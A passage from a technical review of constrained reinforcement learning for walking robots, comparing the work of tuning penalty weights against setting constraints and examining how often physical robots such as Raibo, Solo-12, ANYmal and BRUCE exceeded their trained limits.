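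| Constraints 3 | Gait limit 2.5% | 0.92 | 0% | 0.09 m/s | 2.4% |

With constraints, each fault took one round to fix. The last fault shows the benefit best. Teaching the robot to trot made its feet slide more in both versions. The slip rose from 0.05 to 0.09 metres per second with constraints but stayed below its limit, whereas with penalties it rose from 0.09 to 0.12, and the engineer would have had to adjust the slip weight again.

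This was a toy task, and Kim and colleagues wrote the script and judged the results themselves. The count of nine depends heavily on which weights they chose to try and when they decided a fault was fixed. The searches began at weights of 1, 1 and 100 and ended at 10,000, 1,000 and 10,000. An engineer who tried 10,000 first for every fault would probably have needed only four rounds, including one to lower the slip weight. Once 10,000 had worked for the first fault, it would have been a reasonable guess for the second and third.

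They also judged the two versions by different standards. In the second round with penalties, body contact was down to 2%, which would have met the constrained version's limit, but they counted it as a failure and trained again. At the end, they accepted 0.12 metres per second of slip and a 3% gait mismatch, both over the constrained version's limits. The constrained robot also had a higher velocity reward, so constraints gave a better result here, and gave it sooner.

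The time saved by avoiding six rounds of training depends on how long each round takes. For KAIST's full walking controller, training the teacher policy alone took about 24 hours, so six rounds would have taken about six days. Seo and colleagues later needed only 15 minutes for a humanoid, so six rounds would take an hour and a half. Faster training has made trial and error much quicker, but someone still has to watch the robot and decide what to change.

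The KAIST experiments on the full controller support the toy example. When Kim and colleagues doubled the weight on torque or on smooth actions, the simulated robot still met all eleven constraints. They also got a real robot to bound by changing only the constraints on its gait, and to crawl under an obstacle by changing only those on its body height and hip angles. An engineer with a dozen interdependent penalties could expect to readjust several after changes like these.

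### Moving to a heavier robot

To test transfer, Kim and colleagues took a twelve-term reward they had laboriously tuned for Raibo and applied it to ANYmal C, a quadruped twice as heavy with differently shaped legs. They did the same with the constrained set-up. Both versions automatically scaled the torque weight to the robot's mass and kept the other reward weights the same.

In simulation, the constrained ANYmal C followed velocity commands about as well as Raibo. The reward-only version followed them poorly, and its hips moved far from their normal position. Raibo's reward included a term to prevent this, but on ANYmal C that term was too weak compared with the others.

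This is better evidence than the toy example, because the failure came from a realistic reward that worked well on its original robot. But the constrained set-up had an advantage, because it used new information about the motors from ANYmal C's description file. A penalty on torque as a percentage of the motor's rating would also adapt to the new robot, but Kim and colleagues didn't report testing one. The test also covered only one pair of robots. The shared reward weights for 13 humanoids show that some rewards transfer much better than this one did.

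Kim and colleagues retuned only one reward coefficient, the one on torque, for their seven robots. They set values from 0.001 for the humanoid Atlas to 0.03 for the small quadruped Mini-cheetah, which the program then scaled for each robot's mass. They adjusted the coefficient after watching how each robot moved, but don't say how many attempts this took.

They changed several limits too. The minimum foot clearance was 7 centimetres for the larger quadrupeds, 5 for the smaller ones and 15 for Atlas. Atlas has box-shaped feet in the simulator, so they raised its slip limit from 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second. To stop Atlas from spreading its legs too far, they chose its hip range by watching online videos of the robot walking. These limits are easier to choose than reward weights, but an engineer still has to choose them for each robot.

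#### A new formula for following commands

On Raibo itself, the reward-only controller followed commands better, with an average squared velocity error of 0.36 against 0.50 for the constrained controller. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difference in tracking rewards. The constrained controller's reward subtracted the squared error, while the reward-only version used an exponential that is highest when the error is zero.

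When they put the exponential into the constrained version, its error fell to 0.37, but the robot used 19% more torque. They also had to raise the tracking coefficient $k_c$ from 10 to 200 and the torque coefficient from 0.005 to 0.03, which made tracking count about 3.3 times as much relative to torque. With equal coefficients, the two formulas are about equally steep near zero error, contrary to the paper's argument that the exponential is steeper there. The new weighting could explain much of the improvement. Constraints had shortened the reward to three terms, but the balance between those terms still mattered.

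ANYmal C had an error of 0.55 with the new coefficients applied unchanged. Kim and colleagues consider this similar to the result of the first transfer test and conclude that constraints make a set-up transfer well, whatever the reward formula.

### Five hand-written rewards for Tachyon 3

Ishihara and colleagues tested whether their six-legged robot Tachyon 3 could learn to stand up from rewards. They measured the robot's distance from standing with a single number, $p$, which combines the angles, positions and speeds of all its leg joints and is zero when the robot stands still and upright. Every reward function subtracted one point for falling over, but each scored the pose differently.

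| Reward | Points for the pose |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1/(p+1)$ at the last step only |
| 2 | $-0.001p$ at every step |
| 3 | The increase in $1/(p+1)$ at every step, and its full value at the last |
| 4 | $1/(p+1)$ at every step |
| 5 | $e^{-p}$ at every step |

None of the five got the simulated robot to the upright pose. The third came closest. For a fair comparison, Ishihara and colleagues gave the constrained version only two kinds of constraint, on the final pose and on falling. It succeeded, with a pose score of 0.925 out of 1.

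The policy trained with all five kinds of constraint then ran on the real robot without further training. The robot stood up from all 19 starting poses, ten from the simulation tests and nine harder ones with its knees extended. In simulation, the policy also worked on bumps of up to 5 centimetres and a 10-degree slope, although it had trained only on flat ground.

Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that a working reward may exist. An obvious sixth candidate, based on their own method, would subtract a weighted error for each leg joint at the last step, using the multipliers from the end of training as the weights. Testing it would show whether the difficulty was finding the weights or whether changing them during training helped.

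The five rewards also had disadvantages unrelated to their weights. They combined all the joints into one number, whereas the constrained version had a separate constraint for each of the twelve leg joints and could put more pressure on whichever joint was lagging. Also, $1/(p+1)$ is nearly flat when $p$ is large, so a robot far from standing gains little reward by improving. A reward that penalised each joint's error separately might have done better.

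The experiment does show the value of adding requirements one at a time. Without a constraint to keep the body level, the robot finished tilted by about 4 to 5 degrees. Adding the constraint cut this to 0.06 degrees, with no weights to readjust by hand and almost no loss in the pose score. However, PPO-Lagrangian and CaT failed on this task, so an engineer who had started with either would have needed to try another algorithm.

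### Hundreds of penalty weights in a video game

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) searched for weights more systematically in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a project at the game company Ubisoft. They trained a game character to reach a goal under up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights per requirement, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

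| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

This grid search is crude because good weights can lie between the values it tests. Roy and colleagues concede that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would help. The trend is still convincing because each new requirement both added combinations to try and made good ones rarer.

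The character learned to satisfy each of five constraints separately, but when Roy and colleagues imposed all five together, it satisfied them but didn't learn to reach the goal. They solved this problem by adding a constraint that it must reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Training was even faster when they let this constraint's multiplier increase the weight of the main reward.

In another test, they required that the character never touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this with a feasible limit after 7.5 million of the 10 million training steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that training collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight of the main reward always sum to 1.

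With these two changes, the method also worked in a larger game world with four constraints. Other engineers can now reuse the changes, but someone first had to work out why training had failed. Roy and colleagues count every run in the penalty search but leave out the runs it took to develop the constrained method.

### What engineers tune instead

The KAIST controller has three reward terms, while the earlier quadruped controllers that Kim and colleagues list for comparison have between six and 14. But it also has 11 constraints, which bring its total to 14, as many terms as the longest of those rewards. The saving in engineering work therefore has to come from each number being easier to choose.

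| What the engineer chooses | Example | How the team chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limits | Torque of 3 newton-metres in CaT | From what the motors can take |
| Style limits | Body tilt of 0.1 radians in CaT | By judgement |
| Barrier settings | $t$ = 100 and $\alpha$ = 0.02 at KAIST | Checked against values ten times higher and lower |
| Termination probabilities | 1 for hard constraints in CaT, 0.05 rising to 0.25 for soft ones | By sorting the constraints into two groups |
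| Multiplier settings | Step size of 0.1, with an update every 5,000 iterations, at Sony | Not reported |
| Where a rule applies | CaT's style limits hold only on flat ground | By a threshold on how uneven the ground is |
| Which constraints to include | Reaching the goal in 99% of episodes at Ubisoft | Added after training stalled |

Engineers need to choose many of these settings only once. KAIST used the same barrier settings for all seven robots, and CaT needs only two groups of termination probabilities, whereas a reward with 60 penalties could need 60 weights.

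Other settings depend on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the Lagrange multiplier, choosing the cap by testing eight fixed penalty weights between 0.3 and 1,000 in each simulated environment. The cap is the largest weight up to which the policy keeps more than 75% of the reward it earns with no penalty. It was 1 for a simple navigation task and 30 for a simulated four-legged robot. Automatic multipliers are supposed to replace this kind of search, although here the search only has to find a rough upper bound. Panchal and colleagues' training collapsed after a change to one setting, and Huang and colleagues tried several energy limits for BRUCE.

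Even a limit in familiar units can be hard to choose if nobody knows what the robot can achieve. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers first had to train an unconstrained policy to find the usual range of costs. Roy and colleagues avoid this step by limiting how often something happens, since a percentage means the same thing in any task. That works for limiting how often an agent touches lava, but an engineer who caps energy use still needs to know roughly how much energy walking requires.

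#### Style rules on stairs

Chane-Sane and colleagues found that a sensible limit can ruin performance if it applies in the wrong place. Their style rules for the small quadruped Solo-12 limited its body tilt and hip angles, and set how long each foot should stay in the air and how many feet should touch the ground. On flat ground these rules produce a natural walk. A robot climbing stairs has to tilt its body, so they switched the rules off wherever the ground was uneven.

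To test this decision, they also trained policies with the style rules always on. They ran both versions on the real robot, where each of four policies attempted each obstacle ten times.

| Obstacle | Style rules always on | Style rules on flat ground only |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, facing forwards | 50% | 100% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 40% | 42.5% |
| Slope | 30% | 97.5% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 17.5% | 77.5% |
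| Average success | 34.4% | 79.4% |

The engineer has to know when each constraint should apply, even if its limit is in physical units. A tilt limit of 0.1 radians is clear but wrong for a robot climbing onto a platform. A fixed penalty on tilt could cause the same problem, and an engineer could switch off either one on rough ground. But a small penalty lets the robot tilt when climbing earns enough reward, while a constraint is meant to prevent that trade-off.

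People who are not robotics engineers also misjudge their own rules. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), users drew traffic rules for a mobile robot on a map. A program then showed them alternative routes, some of which broke the rules, and they chose which they preferred. All but one user accepted some of the alternatives, and the revised rules improved task performance by 14% on average. The program used a weight to represent how much each rule mattered.

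### What later projects say

Several later research teams have accepted the argument. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), from the Toulouse laboratory that developed CaT, uses CaT's terminations to avoid "difficult-to-tune reward penalties". *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the penalties but adjusts their weights automatically as the robot nears a threshold, so the engineer sets thresholds instead of weights. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) cites the KAIST experiments as showing that constraints are easier to tune, but points out that CaT's terminations interact with the reward design.

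This is weak evidence that constraints save time. Engineers who adopt a method presumably expect it to help, but none of these papers measured how long the work took. Wang and colleagues also write that constraints make reward engineering much less complex, but they too cite earlier work for this and add no new measurement.

### How people design rewards

Researchers have studied how designers work with rewards, but not how they work with constraints. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to solve a small puzzle in which a simulated creature on a grid had to avoid hunger for as long as possible, but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose a learning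 algorithm and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. For 53% of them, the final reward didn't describe the task correctly in every layout of the grid. One participant's reward was highest for a creature that stayed at the water and drank forever. Most participants had ranked the four situations from best to worst without considering how the points would add up over time.

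A limit might prevent some of these mistakes. "Hungry on at most 30% of steps" applies to the whole run, so the designer has to think about totals. But the designer could still choose a limit that no creature can meet, and Booth and colleagues didn't test limits.

They also found that a reward can work with one algorithm and fail with another. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 had tried and rejected a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they finally chose. Changing the algorithm can therefore mean tuning the reward again. A torque limit in newton-metres stays correct when the algorithm changes, although in the Sony experiments some algorithms could not learn from it.

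*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts adjustments more closely. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences between pairs of recorded landings. All of them saw the total reward for each landing, and six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert.

| | Without the agreement score | With the agreement score |
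|---|---|---|
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |
| Landings on the target, after training | 20% | 63% |

Participants with the score also reported 30% lower mental workload. They still needed 44 adjustments for eight weights, which supports the complaint that tuning is laborious. Nobody trained a policy between adjustments, because Muslimani and colleagues judged training too slow for an interactive study. A robotics engineer who had to wait for training after every change would make fewer changes and learn more from each.

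### A study that could settle the question

No published study appears to have compared how long engineers take when using constraints and when using penalties. Earlier studies have used most of the methods such a comparison would need. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) timed people designing rewards for several environments, either one at a time or all together. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gave practitioners different kinds of help in choosing between rewards, and asked them about workload and time.

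*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) is the closest study in subject. Fourteen robotics experts wrote rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds, and the researchers judged the results by counting violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the track. The researchers mention that these criteria could have served as hard constraints, but they kept the criteria out of the reward. The study had no second group of experts who could use the criteria as constraints, so it doesn't show whether constraints would have reduced the experts' work.

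A decisive study would ask perhaps 30 engineers to each train two similar simulated walking robots, one with penalties and the other with constraints, in random order. Each engineer would use both methods because engineers differ greatly in skill. Both methods would run on the same simulator and hardware, with the same underlying algorithm where possible. Someone with no stake in either method would set the acceptance tests in advance. The researchers would record the hours each engineer worked and the number of training runs before the robot passed, including failed runs.

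If every test has the form "torque above the limit on no more than 1% of steps", the engineers using constraints have an advantage, because they can copy the numbers into their code. Not all real requirements have this form, so the study should include one without a number, such as a natural-looking walk, scored by judges who don't know which method produced each video.

After the robot passes, the engineers should adapt their set-up to a heavier robot and then to one changed requirement, and the time this takes should also be measured. The KAIST transfer test suggests that constraints may save more time in adapting a set-up than in first designing it. In a third condition, a program should search for the penalty weights, using the same acceptance tests. If that took the engineers no longer than using constraints, the benefit would come from stating requirements as numbers, and it would matter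 little whether the training algorithm handled them as constraints.

Nine rounds would take more than a week at 24 hours per training run, which helps explain why nobody has made this comparison. At 15 minutes per run, they take two and a quarter hours, and each engineer could finish the first stage with both methods in a day or two. Constraints would probably have a clear advantage for torque, joint speed and contact, where the engineer knows the acceptable level in advance. The difference is likely to be much smaller for walking style, because the engineer would have to find the right limits by watching the robot, much as with reward weights.

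## Whether walking robots kept their limits

Many hardware tests don't show whether a real robot keeps the limits it learned in simulation, because they report task success, as with Tachyon 3's 19 successful stands, or average smoothness, as with DeCap on the Unitree G1. Three teams did count how often a physical quadruped broke the limits it had trained with. All three reported small figures, but they counted violations in different ways.

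### Raibo's 25 minutes outdoors

Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data while Raibo walked a hiking route and a campus route. In the outdoor tests, the robot ran over grass at 2 metres per second and climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second. Its sensors could directly measure three of the eleven constrained quantities. The table gives the average cost of each, where 0.025 means 2.5%.

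| Quantity out of range | Limit | In simulation | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Raibo stayed well within all three limits. The torque cost was twice as high on the real robot as in simulation, but both figures are so rounded that the true ratio could be anywhere from one to five. The ground was also different, so the comparison is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy. The result is more informative about the student network that ran on the robot, which seems to have learned from its teacher to stay within the limits, although its own training included no constraints.

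These costs are averages over twelve joints. If $c$ is the average cost and $p$ is the share of time steps on which at least one joint is out of range, then

$$c \le p \le 12c.$$

The lower bound applies if all twelve joints always go out of range together, and the upper bound applies if only one does at a time. The next table shows Raibo's converted figures.

| | Steps with any joint out of range | Time in 25 minutes |
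|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2.5% to 30% | 38 seconds to 7.5 minutes |
| Joint angle | 0.7% to 8.4% | 11 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| Joint speed | 0.1% to 1.2% | 1.5 to 18 seconds |
| Joint torque | 0.2% to 2.4% | 3 to 36 seconds |

The true values are probably nearer the upper ends, since a walking robot rarely pushes all its joints to their limits at once.

### Solo-12 on an obstacle course

Chane-Sane and colleagues used the stricter count, in which a time step is a violation if any joint's torque exceeds 3 newton-metres. They tested two versions of CaT on the real Solo-12. One, also used in the test of style rules, rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed, and the other made this a constraint as well. The robot made 160 attempts with each version, 40 on each obstacle. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position to supply the policy with the shape of the surrounding ground.

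| Obstacle | Speed as reward: success | Speed as reward: torque violations | Speed as constraint: success | Speed as constraint: torque violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, facing forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, walking sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

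Solo-12's policy acts 50 times a second, so a violation rate of 0.5% means one time step over the limit every four seconds on average, and 1.7% means one about every 1.2 seconds. The rate varied widely between obstacles. When the robot climbed the 24-centimetre platform with speed as a constraint, it exceeded the limit about once every 0.6 seconds.

The version with speed as a reward often stopped at the stairs instead of crossing them sideways. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle uses little torque, so waiting lowers its violation rate. This may explain part of the difference on the sideways stairs, but not the difference on the slope, where both versions nearly always succeeded and the one with speed as a constraint still had four times as many violations. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this version is more likely to try unsafe movements because it has to follow the command.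 Making speed a constraint may therefore have made the robot worse at keeping its torque limit.

Solo-12's average torque violation rates, 0.5% and 1.7%, both fall inside Raibo's possible range of 0.2% to 2.4%, so the published figures can't show which robot kept its torque limit better, even ignoring the different motors and terrain. They also don't show how much of the good behaviour came from constraints, because neither test included a policy trained with ordinary penalties.

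### ANYmal in simulation and in reality

*Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion* (Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis, 2020) reports the earliest of the three measurements, which compares the same limits in simulation and on the robot. The researchers trained ANYmal, a 33-kilogram quadruped, to follow velocity commands. They limited joint speed to 15 radians per second and joint acceleration to 300 radians per second squared.

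The policy learned partly by copying a conventional trotting controller and partly by trial and error. For each restricted quantity, mild excesses reduced the reward, larger ones counted as constraint violations, and the worst ended the episode. The robot also received a bonus for getting back within a limit.

Constrained training alone had made no progress after 5 billion simulated steps, so Gangapurwala and colleagues replaced the constraints with penalties for most of the training. They tuned the penalty weights by experiment and imposed the actual constraints only in the last 36 rounds of training. Kim and colleagues later criticised the method for needing this tuning. The method did save reward tuning, since an unconstrained policy needed at least 20 rounds of it before it walked similarly.

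They recorded five minutes of data from the real robot at 400 readings per second.

| Violation | Constrained policy, real robot | Constrained policy, simulation | Unconstrained policy, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed above the limit | 0.0196% | 0.00119% | 1.17% |
| Joint acceleration above the limit | 0.0490% | 0.00178% | 1.25% |

The real robot broke its speed limit about 16 times more often than the simulated one and its acceleration limit about 28 times more often, though violations were still extremely rare. The real robot carried sensors that added about 10% to its mass and were missing from the simulation, which may explain some of the increase.

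Measurement error may also account for some of it. If the team calculated acceleration from successive speed readings, which were 2.5 milliseconds apart, an error of 0.75 radians per second between two readings would look like an acceleration of 300 radians per second squared.

Gangapurwala and colleagues don't say whether they counted each step in which any joint exceeded its limit or averaged over the joints. A rate of 0.00119% would be 1.4 of the 120,000 steps in five minutes. The number of steps must be whole, so they probably counted individual joint readings, unless the simulated recording had a different length. If they did count individual readings, at least one joint on the real robot could have moved too fast in up to 0.24% of steps and accelerated too much in up to 0.59%. Both figures would still be low.

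The comparison with the unconstrained policy is weaker because Gangapurwala and colleagues did not run that policy on the real robot for this measurement. They also concede that retuning its reward could change its behaviour considerably. They tested the constrained policy with random control delays of up to 17.5 milliseconds, but for that test they reported only how well it followed its speed command.

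### ETH Zurich's five algorithms

*Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) first compared five constrained algorithms in simulation. An ANYmal C robot had to walk on flat ground while keeping the speed of every joint below 6 radians per second. A later version of the study, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), extends the evaluation to three robot models.

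The "N" in the table marks versions that put the reward and cost estimates on a common scale before combining them. IPO is the barrier method that KAIST adapted. CRPO increases the reward when the policy is within its limit and reduces the cost when it is over. FOCOPS works out an ideal policy, then fits the network to it.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violations per episode | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
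| PPO without limits | 24.96 | 533 | – |
| N-P3O | 24.13 | 0.49 | 1 |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 | 5 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.68 | 0.99 | 5 |
| N-IPO | 24.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 | 5 |

All the constrained algorithms except FOCOPS nearly eliminated violations, and N-P3O and N-IPO did so with almost no loss of reward. Lee and colleagues chose N-P3O for the real robot mainly because it worked on the first attempt. With ordinary P3O, they had to raise the penalty weight from 1 to 120 to reduce violations from 62 to about 1 per episode. PPO-Lagrangian earned barely any reward at two of its five settings, and FOCOPS did the same at four.

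The form of the cost also affected the number and size of violations. With a yes-or-no cost, N-P3O averaged 0.53 violations per episode and a deviation from the limit of 1.02. When the cost was the square of the excess speed, violations rose to 2.77 per episode but the deviation fell to 0.64. Results varied widely between episodes, but the pattern makes sense because only the squared cost grows with the size of the excess. Raibo trained with yes-or-no costs, so some of its violations could have been large even though its violation rates were low.

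#### Stepping off a block

The hardware test used a robot with wheels at the ends of its legs. Lee and colleagues set limits of 6 radians per second on the leg motors' speed and 75 newton-metres on their torque, although the motors could manage about 8 and 100. They compared the constrained policy with one trained using ordinary PPO and penalties for the same quantities.

Both policies exceeded the speed and torque limits on the real robot but stayed within the other limits. When the robot drove over a 20-centimetre block, the constrained policy slowed it down before the drop. The robot's joint speed briefly exceeded the limit twice, but its torque stayed within range. The penalised policy sped the robot up before the drop and exceeded the limits far more often, both at the drop and when the front wheels hit the block.

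Lee and colleagues then commanded the robot to step sideways at 1 metre per second, a speed neither policy could reach. The constrained policy took longer, slower strides than the penalised policy and exceeded the joint-speed limit less. Its average speed error was 0.28 metres per second, compared with 0.30 for the penalised policy, but this difference was much smaller than the variation within each policy.

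Lee and colleagues present recordings of a few movements without giving a violation rate or the number of runs, though they call this strong evidence for constraints. The slower approach to the drop is a convincing example of a limit changing how a robot plans its movement, but it doesn't show how often the policy would keep the limit over an hour of driving.

An engineer who expects some violations can train with a limit below the motor's real one. If the motor can reach 8 radians per second and the training limit is 6, a short peak slightly above 6 doesn't overload it. The policy would have to exceed the training limit by a third to reach the motor's own limit.

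### BRUCE's energy limit

An energy limit is checked by measuring average power rather than the share of steps above some value. Huang and colleagues measured average power on the humanoid robot BRUCE and compared their constrained policy, ECO, with two alternatives.

#### Choosing 60 joules

Huang and colleagues chose the energy limit for a 70-centimetre humanoid by experiment, because no data sheet gives the energy it needs to walk. In simulation, the robot used about 100 joules to walk for 24 seconds at 0.1 metres per second when trained with ordinary PPO, so they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules. They chose 60 joules, or 2.5 watts, the lowest of these limits at which the robot still learned, within 1,500 rounds of training, to stay up about as long as it did with PPO. A finer search could find a stable policy at a still lower limit, such as 50 joules. For faster walking,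 they set limits of 70 joules at 0.15 metres per second and 80 joules at 0.2.

They also tried nine weights for an energy penalty in ordinary PPO. Low weights saved little energy, high ones made the robot fall, and none gave a satisfactory balance. Both methods therefore needed a search, but the search over limits was easier to plan because the PPO result provided an obvious starting point and each limit was itself a target for energy use.

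The algorithm mattered too. P3O took longer to meet the energy limit. IPO exceeded the limit with a penalty coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 10 it met the limit, but the robot fell sooner. CRPO met the limits but trained unstably. PPO-Lagrangian converged to about 60 joules even when Huang and colleagues changed the multiplier's step size by a factor of 100.

#### Power on the real robot

Huang and colleagues tested each controller on the physical BRUCE robot in ten runs of ten seconds. The conventional controller used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next few movements using equations for the robot's motion. They selected runs at similar speeds to make the comparison fair.

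| Controller | Walking speed | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 ± 5.00 W |
| PPO with an energy penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 ± 1.82 W |
| ECO | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 ± 0.85 W |

ECO averaged 30% below its 2.5-watt limit. Huang and colleagues report that PPO used about 2.3 times as much energy as ECO, and model predictive control about 6 times as much. Those ratios come from a graph of accumulated energy in a single run. The averages in the table give ratios of 2.2 and 5.2.

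The limit applied to average power, so power could briefly exceed it. Huang and colleagues describe the power as "near or below" 2.5 watts, and a value one spread above the average would be 2.6 watts. That is harmless if the spread describes changes during a run, but if it describes differences between runs, some entire runs may have exceeded the limit.

Huang and colleagues also tested the policy in two simulators it had not trained in. In Gazebo, it used 2.37 watts at 0.1 metres per second, which was within the limit, but it exceeded the limits by 2% at 0.15 metres per second and by 5% at 0.2. In MuJoCo, it met all three limits. The real robot walked at about 0.12 metres per second, close to the slowest and easiest of these speeds, so nobody knows whether it would have met the limits when walking faster.

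"Energy" here means the mechanical power of the leg motors, calculated as torque times speed. A motor that keeps a knee bent in a fixed position does no mechanical work, but it heats up and drains the battery. The savings in battery power could therefore be larger or smaller than the savings in the table. ECO's policy walked with straighter knees and less knee torque than the other two, so its motors probably heated up less as well. It also bounced less, and in Gazebo it withstood pushes about as well as the PPO policy.

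#### Why only two constraints

Huang and colleagues also added limits on self-collision, foot clearance and the speed of the feet during contact. With all five constraints, the simulated robot fell much sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tested met the self-collision limit. They suspect the network couldn't predict self-collisions from joint angles alone. They argue that humanoids have fewer stable ways to move than quadrupeds because their feet support them over a smaller area.

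The second explanation can't be complete, because Kim and colleagues trained a simulated Atlas, also a humanoid, that met all eleven of its limits, including one on self-collision. The two robots and algorithms differ in many ways, so the cause could be BRUCE's design, the training method or the limits themselves.

### Limits that the hardware imposes

Some limits apply whether or not the policy has learned them. As an electric motor speeds up, it generates a voltage that opposes the battery, leaving less to drive current through the windings. Torque depends on that current, so a fast motor can push less hard. For torque $\tau$ and speed $\omega$, the limit is

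$$-V \le \frac{R}{K_t}\tau + \frac{1}{K_v}\omega \le V,$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $R$ is the resistance of the windings, and $K_t$ and $K_v$ are constants of the motor. At half the speed at which the motor would spin freely, only half of its standstill torque is available.

A robot's description file usually lists one maximum torque and one maximum speed for a joint, but the joint can't reach both at once. A program that reads its limits from this file, as KAIST's does, can therefore allow combinations of torque and speed that the real motor can't produce.

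*Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2023) built the correct torque limit into the simulator. Whenever the policy for KAIST Hound, a 45-kilogram quadruped, commanded too much torque, the simulator applied only what the motor could deliver. The method has no cost or budget, so it isn't a CMDP, and the reward kept all 14 of its terms. The policy still learned to command impossible torques less often. A sudden command for extra torque brought no benefit, and the reward penalised abrupt changes in action.

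Shin and colleagues raised the speed of a treadmill in steps of 0.5 metres per second and counted a speed as reached if the robot kept it up for ten seconds. Hound reached 6.5 metres per second with the policy trained under the motor limit, compared with 4.5 with a policy trained without it. Both policies had reached 6.5 in simulation. On an athletics track, the robot completed all nine of its 100-metre runs without falling.

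The experiment is good evidence that a policy must account for what its motors can do, but it hardly tests whether a robot stays within a limit it could exceed. A real motor can't exceed the voltage limit, but it can exceed its recommended peak torque, which is set to keep the windings from burning out. Shin and colleagues plotted torque and speed for one leg at top speed, and the real values were close to the simulated ones, but they gave no violation rate.

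#### Front flips on a bicycle robot

The electronics of the Ultra-Mobility Vehicle, a two-wheeled robot about the size of a child's bicycle, shut the robot down if its motors draw too much current. This protects the motors, but during a somersault it would leave the robot unable to control its landing. Landing too fast can also break the frame.

In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) trained this robot to do a front flip from flat ground. They ended an episode as soon as the simulated robot exceeded any limit on landing speed, mechanical power, joint angle, torque or wheel speed. They argue that CaT's gradual penalties teach a robot to recover from violations, and that this is pointless when a single violation can break the robot.

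Chane-Sane and colleagues had found that ending episodes this strictly stopped Solo-12 from learning at all. The bicycle team avoided this by starting with loose limits and tightening them during training. Half of the episodes also began partway through an example flip, so the robot could practise the landing before it mastered the take-off.

A conventional controller produced the first example flip, but it drove the robot off a table and made it collide with itself. Kim, Fahmi and colleagues trained a policy to imitate this flip within the joint-angle limits, recorded its cleaner flip, and trained a second policy to imitate the recording. In simulation, the second policy succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 49% for a policy that imitated the original flip under all the limits.

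The second policy performed flips on two physical robots. In three recorded flips on one of them, no joint reached its angle limit. The team doesn't report how many attempts failed, or how close the robot came to its limits on current, torque and landing speed.

A completed flip provides some indirect evidence, because the robot would have shut down if it had exceeded the current limit. However, the policy was trained with a limit on mechanical power, not current. The two are only loosely related, because a motor pushing against a stationary joint draws current without producing mechanical power. The separate torque limit probably covers most such cases.

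### Learning on the physical robot

These robots' early falls all happened in simulation. A robot that learns on its own hardware has to survive its mistakes, so safety during training matters as much as the behaviour of the finished policy. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) warn in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* that policies that maximise reward alone often switch rapidly between extreme commands, which wears out the machine and wastes energy.

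Falling is the more obvious danger for a walking robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a recovery policy to address unsafe states, as in the Google Research project.

Fast simulators have made safe learning on hardware less urgent. Kim and colleagues chose not to use safe exploration methods because a simulated robot can fall without damage. Training directly on a real robot is still possible, and Chane-Sane and colleagues cite a 2022 project in which a quadruped learned to walk in 20 minutes. Safe learning on hardware would matter more if walking robots had to keep adapting after deployment, as the air hockey arm did under ATACOM.

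### What each team limited and measured

| Robot | Limited in training | Measured on the real robot | Not reported for the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raibo | Eleven quantities, including joint angle, speed and torque | Average cost of 0.007 for angle, 0.001 for speed and 0.002 for torque, over 25 minutes | Foot slip, body contact, gait and five other limits; violations by any joint |
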